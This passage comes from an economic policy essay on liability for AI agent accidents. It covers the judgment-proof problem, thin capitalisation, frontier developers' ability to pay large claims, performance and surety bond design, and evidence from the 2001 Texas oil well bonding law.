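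J. S. Summers's *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983) analysed why negligence works better than strict liability on poor defendants, using a model without insurance. According to Shavell, that analysis overlooked how spending on care reduces the assets left to pay damages. T. Randolph Beard examined this effect in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990). As Trout explains, Beard argues that limited assets act as a subsidy for spending on care. If an accident bankrupts the operator, the money it spent on care would have gone to the victims anyway.

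In the monitoring example, the subsidy is worth only about a cent on the dollar because the chance of an accident is 1%. When accidents are likely, the subsidy can lead a poor injurer to take too much care. Suppose a $12,000 precaution would cut the chance of a $100,000 accident from 60% to 50%. The precaution is wasteful because it prevents only $10,000 of expected harm. But an operator with $90,000 would still buy it. Without the precaution, the operator expects to lose $54,000. With it, the operator expects to lose $51,000, which is the $12,000 spent plus a 50% chance of losing the remaining $78,000.

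Trout credits an important limit on this result to Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci and Gerrit De Geest's *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (2006). The subsidy applies only to precautions that make accidents less likely, not to those that make them less harmful. Suppose better backups would reduce the harm in the monitoring example from $10 million to $5 million. At a 2% chance of an accident, they would be worth $100,000 a year to society but nothing to a strictly liable operator with $2 million, which would lose everything in either case. Many obvious safeguards for agents, such as backups, spending limits and emergency shutdown, work mainly by limiting the damage. An operator with few assets may therefore neglect them under strict liability, even if it takes some trouble to prevent accidents.

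Beard's subsidy also shrinks as accidents become rarer. It might matter for an agent that makes frequent mistakes, but it does almost nothing to correct the incentives for preventing rare catastrophes.

### Assets out of victims' reach

Victims can often collect much less than the injurer owns. In *The Judgment-Proof Society*, Gilles (2006) argues that most Americans are judgment-proof against sizeable claims mainly because the law protects their assets, and only partly because they lack money. State and federal rules shelter much of their income, homes, trusts and retirement savings from people who win lawsuits against them. In Shavell's formula, y should therefore include only assets a court can reach.

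In *The Death of Liability*, LoPucki describes several ways a company can reduce the assets available to pay a judgment. It can borrow against its equipment, which gives the lender first claim on that equipment. It can sell assets to a separate entity that issues securities backed by them, or move assets abroad. It can also own valuable property through one company and do dangerous work through another. Shareholders, including parent companies, do not normally have to pay a company's debts.

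Suppose a group with $20 million moves the agent from the monitoring example into a subsidiary with $1 million. Lawyers call this thin capitalisation, which means giving a company too little money of its own for the risks it takes. When the parent ran the agent under strict liability, it paid for monitoring and its expected cost was $160,000 a year. The subsidiary skips the monitoring and expects to lose $20,000 a year, so the group saves $140,000 a year. The victims' expected uncompensated losses rise from nothing to $180,000 a year.

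Few company laws prevent this at the outset. When Shavell wrote, most American states required no minimum capital to set up a company, and Kentucky had repealed its $1,000 minimum. Courts can sometimes hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary's debts (piercing the corporate veil). Shavell favours extending liability to others who have assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. LoPucki recounts that Richard Posner, a judge and economist of law, proposed in 1976 that every company in a dangerous business be required to post a bond equal to the highest reasonable estimate of its likely tort liability.

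LoPucki expected the problem to spread to the largest companies. In 1996 he argued that legal costs, concern for reputation, business custom and cheap liability insurance had kept them from protecting themselves from liability. But computers were reducing the cost of keeping the necessary records, and he expected that once some companies had protected themselves, competition would push others to follow. Gilles cites critical replies by the legal scholars James White and Steven Schwarcz, who disputed the forecast, and LoPucki answered both.

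Thirty years later, large companies still pay substantial claims. For example, insurance covered only part of the AI developer Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. LoPucki may have been right that companies could avoid paying claims but wrong about how many would choose to. His argument still has some relevance, because AI tools could make the necessary paperwork even cheaper.

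The best-known evidence that firms respond to these incentives comes from environmental harm. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins studied small firms in hazardous industries in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), and Trout counts their work among the research that strongly supports the judgment-proof effect. These industries are a natural place to look for the effect because the harm can be delayed. If a chemical takes 20 years to make people ill, a small firm can distribute its profits and close before anybody sues.

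Small firms may be common in a dangerous trade because specialist contractors do the work more cheaply or because the trade needs little equipment, so their presence alone does not prove that they exist to avoid liability. Oil and gas wells offer a more direct test of that motive, because owners can transfer wells to financially weaker firms. Harm from autonomous agents comes to light sooner than harm from slow poisons; a deleted database, for example, is usually noticed within days. This gives the operator less time to empty its accounts, though it can still start with very little money.

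### Small deployers and agents with accounts

Anyone with a credit card can deploy an agent, so many deployers will have few assets. Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent agreed to a 24,000-franc sponsorship at Davos, said he could not pay even that amount. A consultant with $50,000 in collectible savings might deploy an agent that has access to a client's systems and could do $10 million of damage. If the annual risk is 2% and the consultant could halve it, society would gain from any precaution costing less than $100,000 a year, but under strict liability the consultant would gain only from one costing less than $500 a year.

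Running more agents weakens the incentive. Suppose the operator with $2 million runs 100 unmonitored agents, each with an independent 2% chance of causing $10 million of harm in a year. The first 99 already have an 86% chance of bankrupting the operator. The hundredth adds $200,000 of expected harm but raises the operator's expected loss by only about $5,400.

A lawsuit against a small deployer may not be worth bringing. Gilles estimates that American lawyers generally avoid claims worth less than about $5,000, because they usually work for a third of the award and need that share to cover their costs. They also tend to refuse stronger and larger claims against people who have neither insurance nor assets. A $1 million claim against someone with $5,000 is therefore worth only $5,000 in practice.

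If an agent has its own account holding $5,000 and the victim's lawyer takes a third, the fee is less than $1,700 even if the victim wins the whole balance. That would not pay for much analysis of the agent's logs. With several victims, each would have even less to claim. Such an account could compensate small losses if victims could draw on it without a lawsuit.

Making the account the only source of payment would be dangerous. A company worth $1 billion could then run thousands of agents and risk no more than $5,000 on each, much as a parent company limits its losses through a subsidiary. A law that gave agents legal personality and shielded owners from their agents' debts would have this effect.

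Making the developer liable as well could help victims of small deployers. Developers usually have more money, and they can train an agent to be safer or withdraw a dangerous version, so they meet Shavell's conditions for extending liability. But a developer's ability to pay is also limited.

### How much could a frontier developer pay?

Trout asks whether the companies that build the most advanced models would be judgment-proof if a court held them liable for $20 billion. The figure is a rough upper limit on what commercial insurers would cover for one company. Trout deliberately avoids forecasting how much harm an AI system might do.

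Trout judged from figures available in mid-2025 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars and very large revenues. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not pay. Mistral had annualised revenue of about $30 million and Cohere about $100 million, and much of such companies' value lay in software and staff that victims could not readily turn into cash. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to classify because neither was likely to have $20 billion to spare, but either might have raised it if investors had remained confident.

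Anthropic is far richer now than when Trout made that assessment, which put its annualised revenue at about $2 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October prospectus as showing that it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion. At the end of June, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves among non-bank companies, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*.

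The stock market listing in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Most of that should have gone to the company, which was selling about 97% of the shares on offer under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Existing shareholders were selling the rest. The two sums total roughly $210 billion, before fees and whatever Anthropic has spent since the summer. A $20 billion judgment would take about a tenth of it.

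But much of this money is already committed. Rijo reports that the filing of 2 November lists about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The payments are spread over many years, so they do not stop Anthropic from paying a judgment today. A large lawsuit takes years, though, and the company might spend much of the cash on computing before a court awarded damages. Williams points out that the company could struggle to meet its commitments if revenue growth slowed further. A serious accident could slow growth by driving customers away.

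Suppliers might also compete with victims for a bankrupt developer's remaining assets. Suppose the developer had $200 billion left, owed victims $200 billion and owed suppliers $400 billion for broken contracts. If all the claims ranked equally, each creditor would get a third of what it was owed. Victims would receive about $67 billion, rather than the full $200 billion they could have received if nobody else had made a claim. If suppliers had security over the developer's assets, victims would get even less.

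Insurance would not raise the limit by much. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its insurance may not be enough for the scale of harm from an AI incident, and that insurers may lack the capacity to cover it (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Sellers adds that the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses of others without limit. A single incident could therefore bring claims from customers as well as strangers.

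On these figures, Anthropic could probably pay for a loss in the tens of billions of dollars. A loss of around $200 billion would exhaust its cash even if no supplier made a claim, and it would then have to sell assets or raise new money to pay. Its market value briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day of trading, but it could not count on selling shares at that price after a disaster. It could become judgment-proof well below $200 billion if the accident also reduced its revenue while its computing bills were falling due.

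Owners may still have more at stake than victims can collect. If Anthropic failed, its shareholders could lose investments worth far more than the cash in its accounts. Trout criticises the basic judgment-proof model for counting only current assets and ignoring future profits, which makes it underestimate how much care a profitable developer will take. A start-up that is running out of money has less to protect. If it expects to close next year unless it releases a product quickly, a lawsuit that might arrive in three years gives it little reason to take care.

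Trout concludes that limited assets are not the main distortion among leading developers, and gives more weight to the race for market share and to neglect of safety research. The conclusion surprised Trout, who had earlier argued the opposite and who works for a company that specialises in insuring AI. Part of the argument rests on Trout's intuition that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. That is weak evidence against the judgment-proof model, which also predicts no change for a company that could already pay $20 billion. The model predicts a distortion when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. If a developer and its owners had $200 billion to lose and an accident could cost others $1 trillion, the developer would count only a fifth of the harm, just like the small operator with $2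 million whose agent can cause $10 million of damage.

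## How a performance bond works

An operator with $2 million can't pay in full for a $10 million accident, so it has too little incentive to prevent one. Its victims usually learn of the shortfall only when they try to collect. A regulator that requires a performance bond finds out before the work starts whether the money is available to pay for harm.

### From the first estimate to the release

A company usually posts a performance bond before it gets permission to operate. In the United States, for example, a coal mining operator must post a bond before it can get a permit, so that the regulator has money to restore the land if the operator abandons it (federal surface mining office, *Reclamation Performance Bonds*).

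Boyd (2001), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, recommends setting a bond equal to the cost of the duty it secures when that cost is known. If the cost could fall anywhere within a range, he would use the highest realistic figure, because a lower bond leaves some harm uncompensated and gives the operator too little reason to prevent it. A bond above that figure ties up capital for no benefit.

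Regulators set the required amount in several ways. For ships carrying oil, American rules use a schedule based on the ship's size, type and cargo. Anyone can check the result, but it doesn't depend on how well the ship is run. For a landfill or a mine, an engineer usually estimates the cost of closing the site. Operators often prepare these estimates themselves and have a reason to underestimate, so Boyd wants certified outsiders to audit the estimates.

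Disputes over the required amount can last for years. In 1989, South Carolina's environmental agency proposed that the owner of a hazardous waste site provide $30 million of insurance for injuries to outsiders and a $114 million trust fund for cleanup and closure. The agency raised both figures in 1992, and later decisions changed them again. The owner and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, went to court. By 2000, the court had settled on the higher amounts because the agency had not allowed proper public comment.

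The operator can then post the bond in several forms.

| Form of bond | Who pays if the operator defaults | Cost to the operator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash or certificate of deposit | The regulator draws on the account | The return the money could have earned elsewhere, less any interest | Ties up working capital |
| Letter of credit | A bank | A yearly fee, and often collateral | The bank may decline to renew it |
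| Trust fund | A trustee, from money the operator has paid in | Payments, often over several years | May be half empty when the operator fails |
| Surety bond | A surety, up to the bond's limit | A yearly fee, and sometimes collateral | The surety may fail or leave the market |
| Self-bond | The operator itself | Almost nothing | The operator may have no money by then |

A surety bond usually costs much less than posting cash. Tawil (2003), in *Bonding for Reclaiming Federal Lands*, gives annual costs of 0.37% to 3.5% of face value for mining bonds in the 1980s and 1990s. Boyd reproduces a 1994 price scale of $25 per $1,000 for the first $100,000 of cover, $15 for the next $100,000 and $10 for the following $2 million. On that scale, a $1 million bond cost $12,000 a year. Sureties can charge so little because they specialise in judging which operators will finish the work, and because most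 do.

While the work goes on, the regulator has to monitor both the site and the bond. Under some coal permits, the operator must add to the bond before disturbing each new piece of land, according to the Office of Surface Mining. The regulator must also check that whoever promised to pay still can. Between 1982 and 1986, 10 to 15 sureties in the surface mining market became insolvent, leaving $36 million of bonds without backing. In 2000, the US Treasury removed another large surety, Frontier, from its approved list. Most of Frontier's customers found a replacement, but Boyd reports that the landfill operator Safety-Kleen and the mining company AEI still had not done so a year later. A regulator can order a site without a bond to close, but this cuts off income that a struggling operator needs for the cleanup.

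If the operator defaults, the regulator declares the bond forfeit, and the operator or the surety can challenge that decision in court. The bond's wording determines how much the regulator may take. Many bonds are penal, which means the regulator can take the whole sum for any failure to perform, even one that would cost little to repair. In 1983, a Pennsylvania court confirmed that the state could take a penal mining bond without proving its exact losses.

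An operator that has finished the work applies for release of its bond, which can also lead to disputes. Pennsylvania refused to release one coal company's bond because polluted water was seeping out along a road beside the mine. In 1992, the state's Environmental Hearing Board overruled the refusal because the regulator had not shown that the water came from the mine.

### Sureties and insurers

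Insurance companies sell many surety bonds, but a surety, unlike an insurer, can recover from its customer whatever it pays out. A rich operator therefore has as much reason to be careful with a surety bond as without one, whereas full insurance may make it less careful.

A surety's position is closer to an insurer's when the operator is poor. If the surety pays out $5 million and the operator has only $1 million to repay it, the surety loses $4 million. It therefore has to worry about the operator's conduct as well as its finances. Yet Boyd observes that sureties tend to charge a simple percentage of the bond's face value and look mainly at the risk of bankruptcy, whereas insurers adjust their prices much more to the danger of the activity.

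Sureties can price bonds this way because most bonds secure a known duty. A landfill owner knows it will one day have to cap the site, plant grass over it and test the groundwater, so the only real doubt is whether it will do the work. The same landfill might also leak and poison a neighbour's well, but nobody can predict whether it will or what that would cost. Boyd would use a bond for the capping and insurance for the leak, though he warns against drawing too sharp a line between the two.

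The cost of holding money in reserve depends on whether the expense is certain or only possible. Suppose a mine will certainly need $1 million of restoration in ten years. At 4% interest, a deposit of about $676,000 today would grow to cover it. Now suppose a deployer must keep $1 million in an account because its agent has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident. On average, the money would sit for 50 years before it was needed.

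### What a bond changes in the $10 million example

Suppose the agent in the monitoring example, with its 2% annual chance of causing a $10 million accident, belongs to a strictly liable operator with only $1 million in assets. Spending $60,000 a year on monitoring would halve that chance but save the operator only $10,000 a year in expected liability, so the operator doesn't monitor the agent.

A regulator now requires a $1 million cash bond, which the operator will forfeit if the accident happens. The operator already had $1 million to lose, so monitoring would still save it only $10,000 a year, and the bond does not make it more careful. If the deposit takes all its cash, the operator couldn't pay for monitoring.

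The bond keeps $1 million where victims can get it. Without a bond, the owners could pay themselves a $900,000 dividend before a court rules, leaving $100,000 for the victims. A bank with security over the operator's assets might take that as well. Neither the owners nor the bank can take money from an account pledged to the regulator. In Shavell's model, the bond stops y, the operator's assets, from falling below $1 million. It preserves whatever incentive to take care those assets gave the operator, which would have been a tenth as strong after the dividend.

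This protection is expensive. If the operator's capital costs 8% a year and the account pays no interest, the bond costs $80,000 a year, while the expected payout to victims is only $20,000. If the account pays 5% interest, the cost falls to $30,000, because the operator bears only the difference between the two rates.

The cost of the bond can affect whether the operator runs the agent. If the work brings in $50,000 a year and expected liability without a bond is $20,000, the operator will run the agent. An interest-free bond raises the operator's annual cost to $100,000, so it stops. Society gains here because the agent's expected harm was $200,000 a year. But an agent that caused the same accident once in 10,000 years would also have to earn more than $80,000 a year to cover its bond, because the charge depends on the size of the bond and not on how likely the accident is.

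The bond also does not rise with the amount of activity unless the regulator links the two. Andersen (2021) criticises existing reclamation bonds for being a fixed cost to the operator and proposes linking them to production. For the same reason, a $1 million bond covering any number of agents might discourage an operator from starting up, but would not discourage it from adding a hundredth agent.

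A $5 million cash bond would exclude the operator with $1 million because it lacks the money, whatever its work is worth. That is a good result if the work is worth $50,000 a year, but a bad one if customers value it at $300,000. A monitored agent costs society $160,000 a year in total, so excluding it in the second case would lose society $140,000 a year.

A bond works better against a wealthy group that shields itself with a small subsidiary. The group with $20 million in the earlier example put its agent in a subsidiary with $1 million and stopped monitoring it. If the subsidiary had to post a $10 million cash bond, the parent would have to supply the money and would lose it in an accident. The group could then cut its expected loss from $200,000 to $100,000 a year by monitoring the agent, which would justify spending $60,000 on monitoring. But at 8%, the deposit would cost $800,000 a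 year to cover an expected loss of $100,000, so few agents would earn enough to be worth running.

A surety could reduce that cost and might also let the small operator in. Suppose a surety guarantees $8 million for the operator with $1 million. In an accident, the surety would take the operator's $1 million and lose the other $7 million, so its expected loss is $140,000 a year without monitoring and $70,000 with it. If the surety passes this saving on, monitoring saves the operator $70,000 in fees and $10,000 in its own expected losses, so the operator will spend the $60,000 to monitor. If the surety charges a flat percentage, the operator saves only the $10,000 and won't monitor unless the surety makes monitoring a condition of the bond and checks that it happens.

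Sureties might not offer such a bond, because even with monitoring, the expected loss is close to 1% of the bond's face value before staff costs and profit. A cautious surety might ask the operator for $8 million in collateral, which would bring back the problem the surety was supposed to solve.

### Bonds for activities without precedent

Restoring a mine is familiar work, and even the 2% in the agent example assumes a record of past accidents. The economist Charles Perrings asked what a regulator should do when there is no record. His example of an unexpected harm was thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Firms have little reason to look for such harms in advance, because the losses would come late and fall mostly on other people.

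*Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities* (Perrings 1989) replaces probability with potential surprise, an idea from the economist G. L. S. Shackle. The regulator lists the harms it can imagine and considers how much each would surprise it. It then looks for the worst outcome that would cause little surprise, which Perrings calls the focus loss. A meltdown might be the focus loss for a nuclear plant, whatever its supposed probability.

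Almost every new activity includes some familiar parts, so the bond has two components. For the familiar parts, the regulator uses the ordinary expected loss. For the new parts, it uses the focus loss. In the simplest version the bond is

W = EZ + CZ

where EZ is the expected loss and CZ the focus loss. Suppose a company wants to run a new kind of agent. Its routine mistakes should cost outsiders $200,000, and the worst believable new harm is $10 million, so the bond is $10.2 million. The regulator reviews this figure as evidence comes in.

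These reviews give the company a reason to do research. At 8%, each $1 million off the bond saves it $80,000 a year. Suppose each round of tests costs $100,000, and the first would persuade the regulator to cut the bond by $3 million, the second by $2 million and the third by $1 million. The savings are $240,000, $160,000 and $80,000 a year. A company that looks only one year ahead pays for two rounds and stops, because the third costs more than it saves. This follows Perrings's general rule that a company spends on research until the last dollar reduces the expected cost of the bond by one dollar. If the company expects to hold the bond for several years, the third round is worth paying for too.

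The bond can also delay a launch. If the agent would earn $500,000 a year before the cost of the bond, the company cannot afford a bond above $6.25 million. If the bond is $10.2 million, the company has to keep testing or give up the idea. After two successful rounds of testing, the bond falls to $5.2 million and the company can launch. Perrings compares the company to a job seeker who keeps looking until an offer is good enough. The regulator can spend the interest on the deposit on its own research, and a larger feared loss means more money for that research.

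Costanza and Perrings (1990) developed the idea into a fuller proposal in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*. The operator would pay directly for any known damage and post a bond equal to the best current estimate of the largest potential damage. The bond would be held in an interest-bearing account and returned, with part of the interest, only if the operator could prove that the suspected damage had not happened and would not happen. Otherwise the money would go towards repairing the damage and compensating anyone injured. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, whereas ordinary liability law usually puts it on the victim.

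A performance bond encourages a company to test for suspected harms that it expects to rule out, but discourages it from looking for new ones, because finding one would raise its bond. Perrings concedes that privately funded research would tend to play down environmental costs. Public research funded by the interest on the bonds could partly correct this if it looked for harms that nobody had yet suspected. In the case of thalidomide, which motivated the proposal, a regulator that had not imagined birth defects would not have included them in the bond.

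Potential surprise is also a shaky basis for setting a large bond. Perrings remarks that the Chernobyl disaster may not have changed the probability of a meltdown at similar plants, but it changed how readily people believed in one. Bonds would rise after every well-publicised accident, even for firms whose own risks had not changed. Perrings's companion paper, *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research*, describes the worst imagined loss as only a starting point that research can bring down. This answers the objection best when a few years of testing can establish how harmful an activity is. It is less convincing for an activity that keeps changing, because evidence about last year's version may not justify a smaller bond for this year's.

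### Wrongful forfeiture, shortage of cash and contract law

Economists who knew a similar idea from labour markets soon criticised the assurance bond. An employer could ask workers to post a bond and forfeit it if they shirked, but few employers do. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy 1991, published in *Ecological Economics* in 1993) draws on the reasons for this to identify three problems with environmental bonds.

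A performance bond can create moral hazard for whoever holds the money. An employer who keeps forfeited bonds gains by accusing honest workers of shirking, and a regulator short of funds might find fault with a site that the operator had restored properly. If operators expect this, the bond gives them less reason to be careful, since they may lose their money either way.

Boyd considers the fear exaggerated. Courts can read a bond's terms and decide whether the operator met them. A regulator must establish liability before it takes the money, and it cannot use the bond for claims its terms don't cover. He cites a construction case in which a Georgia court refused to let injured people share in a bond meant for suppliers and workers. The Pennsylvania coal company with the seepage beside its mine also got a fair hearing.

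This is a good answer for ordinary reclamation bonds, but not for the assurance bond. The coal company won because the state had the burden of proof and could not trace the water. Under the rule that Costanza and Perrings propose, the company would have had to show that the water came from somewhere else, and it might well have lost. Shifting the burden of proof protects the public from harms that are hard to trace, but it also removes one of the operator's main protections against a regulator that wants the money. An independent tribunal could decide on forfeiture, and the money could go to victims rather than the regulator's budget. Penal bonds need such safeguards most, since a small lapse can cost the operator the whole sum.

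A second problem is that many firms do not have the cash, so they usually buy a surety bond. The record on whether these bonds are available at a reasonable price is mixed, though Boyd was confident in 2001 that private markets had always provided the necessary products at such a price. GAO's *Surface Mining* (1988), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, found that some sureties were asking coal operators for collateral worth 100% of the bond. In 2002, after heavy losses on other business, sureties cut back again. One analysis that Tawil cites put the price increases at between 20% and 500%. Two companies that took over a book of 800 bonds decided not to serve any firm worth less than $50 million. On federal land under the Bureau of Land Management, surety bonds fell from 60% of hard-rock mining assurance in 1999 to 20% in 2002.

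Tawil expected the shortage to ease once higher premiums had rebuilt the sureties' capital. This may have happened in the coal market, where surety bonds made up $7.8 billion of the $10.2 billion of assurance for American mines by 2017 (Early and Gorton 2022, *Reclamation Bonds*). Still, a small operator that needs a bond in a bad year cannot wait for the market to recover, and an industry-wide total does not show how many small firms went without bonds.

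Smith (2022), in *Can environmental bonds manage policy-induced risks?*, proposes letting people trade futures contracts linked to the outcome that the bond covers, with their trades acting as implicit loans to the operator. Traders would also have a reason to watch the operator and expose a breach. This might work for a widely shared risk with a public measure of success, but one small company's agent would probably attract too few traders, and anyone who had bet on an accident could profit by causing one.

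The labour literature describes another option when someone lacks the cash for a bond. An employer can pay new workers less than the job is worth and long-serving workers more. Workers fired for shirking then lose the higher pay they would have earned later, which deters shirking as a bond would, without requiring a deposit. A revocable licence that becomes more valuable over time could have a similar effect on firms, but it would not provide any money for victims.

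The third problem is that common-law courts generally refuse to enforce a private agreement that sets a penalty far above any likely loss, which is one reason an employer cannot demand a huge bond. Legislatures can make an exception for public bonds, and in the Pennsylvania mining cases courts enforced penal bonds under a statute. Boyd adds that both sides accepted the penalty in advance, but that is less reassuring when an operator must accept the regulator's terms or stay out of business. The limit also still applies to private contracts, such as one in which a customer asks a deployer for a bond.

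### Carbon storage and the life of a promise

*Environmental bonds and the challenge of long-term carbon sequestration* (Gerard and Wilson, 2009) points to the success of bonds in making defendants appear in court, builders finish projects and taxpayers pay. These cases are well suited to bonds. Everybody can see whether a defendant appeared on the set date, the sum is known at the start, and the person who could lose the money controls the result. The bond also ends fairly soon, so it does not tie up capital for long. The evidence is less encouraging for oil wells and mines, where some of these conditions are missing.

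Gerard and Wilson ask whether bonds could also secure the long-term care of underground carbon dioxide storage sites. Held and Edenhofer (2008) had already proposed such a bond in *CCS-Bonds as a superior instrument to incentivize secure carbon sequestration*. Storage suits a bond in some ways, because the operator chooses the site and controls the injection, and a deposit would give it a reason to do both well. But the gas must stay underground, and someone must keep checking for leaks, long after the operator has stopped earning money from the site.

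A surety bond is poorly suited to such a long promise. Tawil reports that in 2002 sureties were already reluctant to accept obligations of more than five years. A surety may also stop covering a company that no longer exists to pay the yearly fee. Cash would outlast the company, but its owners would have to give up the use of the money for decades. Once the company has dissolved, the threat of forfeiture no longer influences anyone, unless its former owners are still waiting for a refund.

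Some people in the mining industry have suggested splitting the duty according to how long each part lasts. In the version Tawil describes, a surety bond would cover regrading the land, which takes a few years, and other instruments would cover treating polluted water, which may never end. A storage company could similarly post a bond for sealing its wells and for the first years of monitoring. A fund financed by a fee on each tonne of gas could pay for the later years, though it would do little to make the company careful unless the fee was higher at riskier sites.

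## Whether bonds reduce damage: evidence from oil and gas wells

An oil well, like a carbon store, leaves its operator with a duty after the income stops. The operator must plug the well by removing old equipment and sealing the hole at several depths so that oil and gas cannot leak. If the operator has gone out of business or cannot be found, the well is called an orphan and usually stays open until a government pays to plug it. Shavell's theory predicts that operators with few assets will leave more orphans, and that bonds should reduce the number. Texas provided a good test in 2002, when it tightened its bonding rules statewide.

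### The Texas law of 2001

The Railroad Commission of Texas, the state's oil and gas regulator, was monitoring more than 355,000 wells in 2001. Texas had more than 100,000 inactive wells, and the state was paying $4,000 to $5,000 to plug each abandoned one, according to the House Research Organization's *Continuing the Railroad Commission of Texas* (2001). Operators already had to provide financial assurance, but some of the accepted forms gave the state little to draw on. An operator with an acceptable environmental record could pay $100 a year. Others could pay 3% of the bond they would otherwise need, or give the state a first claim on their equipment.

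S.B. 310, a June 2001 law, replaced these options in stages. According to the Senate Research Center's *S.B. 310 Bill Analysis* (2001), the final version let an operator file an individual bond of $2 per foot of each well's depth, a blanket bond for all its wells, or a letter of credit or cash deposit of the same amount. Until September 2004, an operator could instead pay a non-refundable $1,000 a year under certain conditions. Under the Texas Statutes, the blanket bond is $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more.

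*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), by the economist Judson Boomhower, measured what happened after the rule. The paper calls the rule an insurance requirement, while its appendix calls it a bond requirement. Both names fit a surety bond, because the surety bears the loss if the operator is bankrupt. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) adds that premiums depended on an operator's ability to cover environmental costs and on its safety record. That is closer to insurance pricing than the flat percentages Boyd described. Operators could also satisfy the law with a cash deposit, which provides no insurance.

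### A bond that arrived month by month

Texas oil and gas operators renew their licences every year, in a month that the commission assigns. The new rule took effect in March 2002 and applied to each operator at its next renewal. An operator with a March renewal needed a bond immediately, while one with a February renewal did not need one until February 2003. For several months, Boomhower could therefore compare firms already subject to the rule with firms that were not yet subject to it but faced the same oil price. Operators could not choose their month, and the monthly groups had similar average output and numbers of leases.

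The data cover 10,489 operators that produced oil or gas between March 1997 and February 2008. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* divides firms into fifths by output, and those in the smallest fifth produced at most 1,100 barrels of oil a year, or the equivalent in gas. Eighty percent of firms had annual revenue of about $1 million or less, and many of the comparisons below treat the smallest 80% as small.

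The share of operators leaving the industry rose by about 5 percentage points in the year of the rollout, from a normal rate of around 10%. Estimates range from 4.8 to 6.6 points, depending on the method. A separate calculation for firms already producing before 1997 shows where the departures were concentrated.

| Year beginning in March | All firms | Smallest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Largest fifth |
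|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9.2% | 16.5% | 9.9% | 8.2% | 6.4% | 7.0% |
| 2002 (rollout) | 14.9% | 28.3% | 22.1% | 13.5% | 9.2% | 7.1% |
| 2003 | 5.5% | 8.4% | 6.6% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 4.3% |

Exit among the largest firms hardly changed. The low exit rates in 2003 suggest that the bond only hastened the departure of some small firms that would have left soon anyway, although rising oil prices also helped the survivors. A national shock is unlikely to explain the jump in 2002, because neighbouring Louisiana had no similar increase. Using Louisiana as a comparison gives an effect of 7.5 points.

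### Fewer orphans and violations

Before the rule, departing firms orphaned about 0.08 wells per lease they operated (a lease is a tract that an operator has the right to drill). Firms that left from March 2003 onwards, all of which had renewed under the new rule, orphaned about 0.025 wells per lease. The total number of wells orphaned fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Nearly all the improvement came from small firms, since large ones had orphaned few wells to begin with.

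Boomhower counted orphan wells in a state database from March 2014, which leaves out any that Texas had already plugged. This probably makes the fall in orphan wells look smaller than it was, because the state had more time to plug the older ones.

The fall may be due partly to firms behaving better when they had a bond to lose, and partly to the departure of firms that would have abandoned their wells. Those departures are useful, but the state has no bond to draw on when an operator leaves without posting one, so in 2002 Texas still depended on departing firms to plug their wells or sell them to somebody who would.

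Boomhower counted the cases in which the commission shut down production on a lease for violating the rules on water protection or on plugging inactive wells. These cases fell by about 23%. The improvement again came from small firms and began around June 2001, when the law passed. Operators had a reason to improve early if a surety was going to examine their record before selling them a bond.

The evidence on violations is weaker than the evidence on exit. It compares the years before and after June 2001 without using the staggered renewals, and the estimated fall in violations is only about twice its standard error. The same law also raised several fees, but these were probably too small to matter. The doubled cleanup fee, at five-eighths of a cent a barrel, cost a firm producing 1,100 barrels a year about $7. Well blowouts, which are sudden uncontrolled releases, fell by 69% relative to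 the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% with Louisiana as the comparison. But those figures cover the whole state and do not show whether the newly bonded firms accounted for the decline.

Boomhower estimates the damage from an orphan well at about $119,900, but warns that the figure depends on many strong assumptions. At that value, 13 fewer orphan wells a month would save about $19 million a year. Groundwater contamination accounts for $109,000 of the damage per well, and Boomhower values it partly from a survey that asked Texans how much they would pay to prevent it. If only the state's cost of plugging each well is counted, $8,600 in present value, the saving would be about $1.3 million a year. The bonds clearly reduced the number of orphan wells, but their benefit in dollars is much less certain.

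### Where the oil production went

Small firms' output fell by about 5% when the bond requirement began to apply to them. Boomhower found no measurable drop at licence renewal in the three years before the rollout or the three years after it, so the bond probably caused the fall.

Much of this production moved to other firms. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 15.6% of leases changed operator during the rollout year, compared with 9% in the surrounding years. For their better leases, the figures were 12.8% and 3.9%. The sales clustered in the month of the seller's licence renewal and the two months before it, as one would expect if firms were selling to avoid posting a bond.

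Boomhower finds that most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records. The production that stopped was expensive to run, and its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit. Opponents of the bill warned in 2001 that small and new operators without a track record would struggle to get bonds, and small firms did bear most of the burden. According to the American Economic Association's summary, the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. This supports the case for screening, though some careful firms may have left too.

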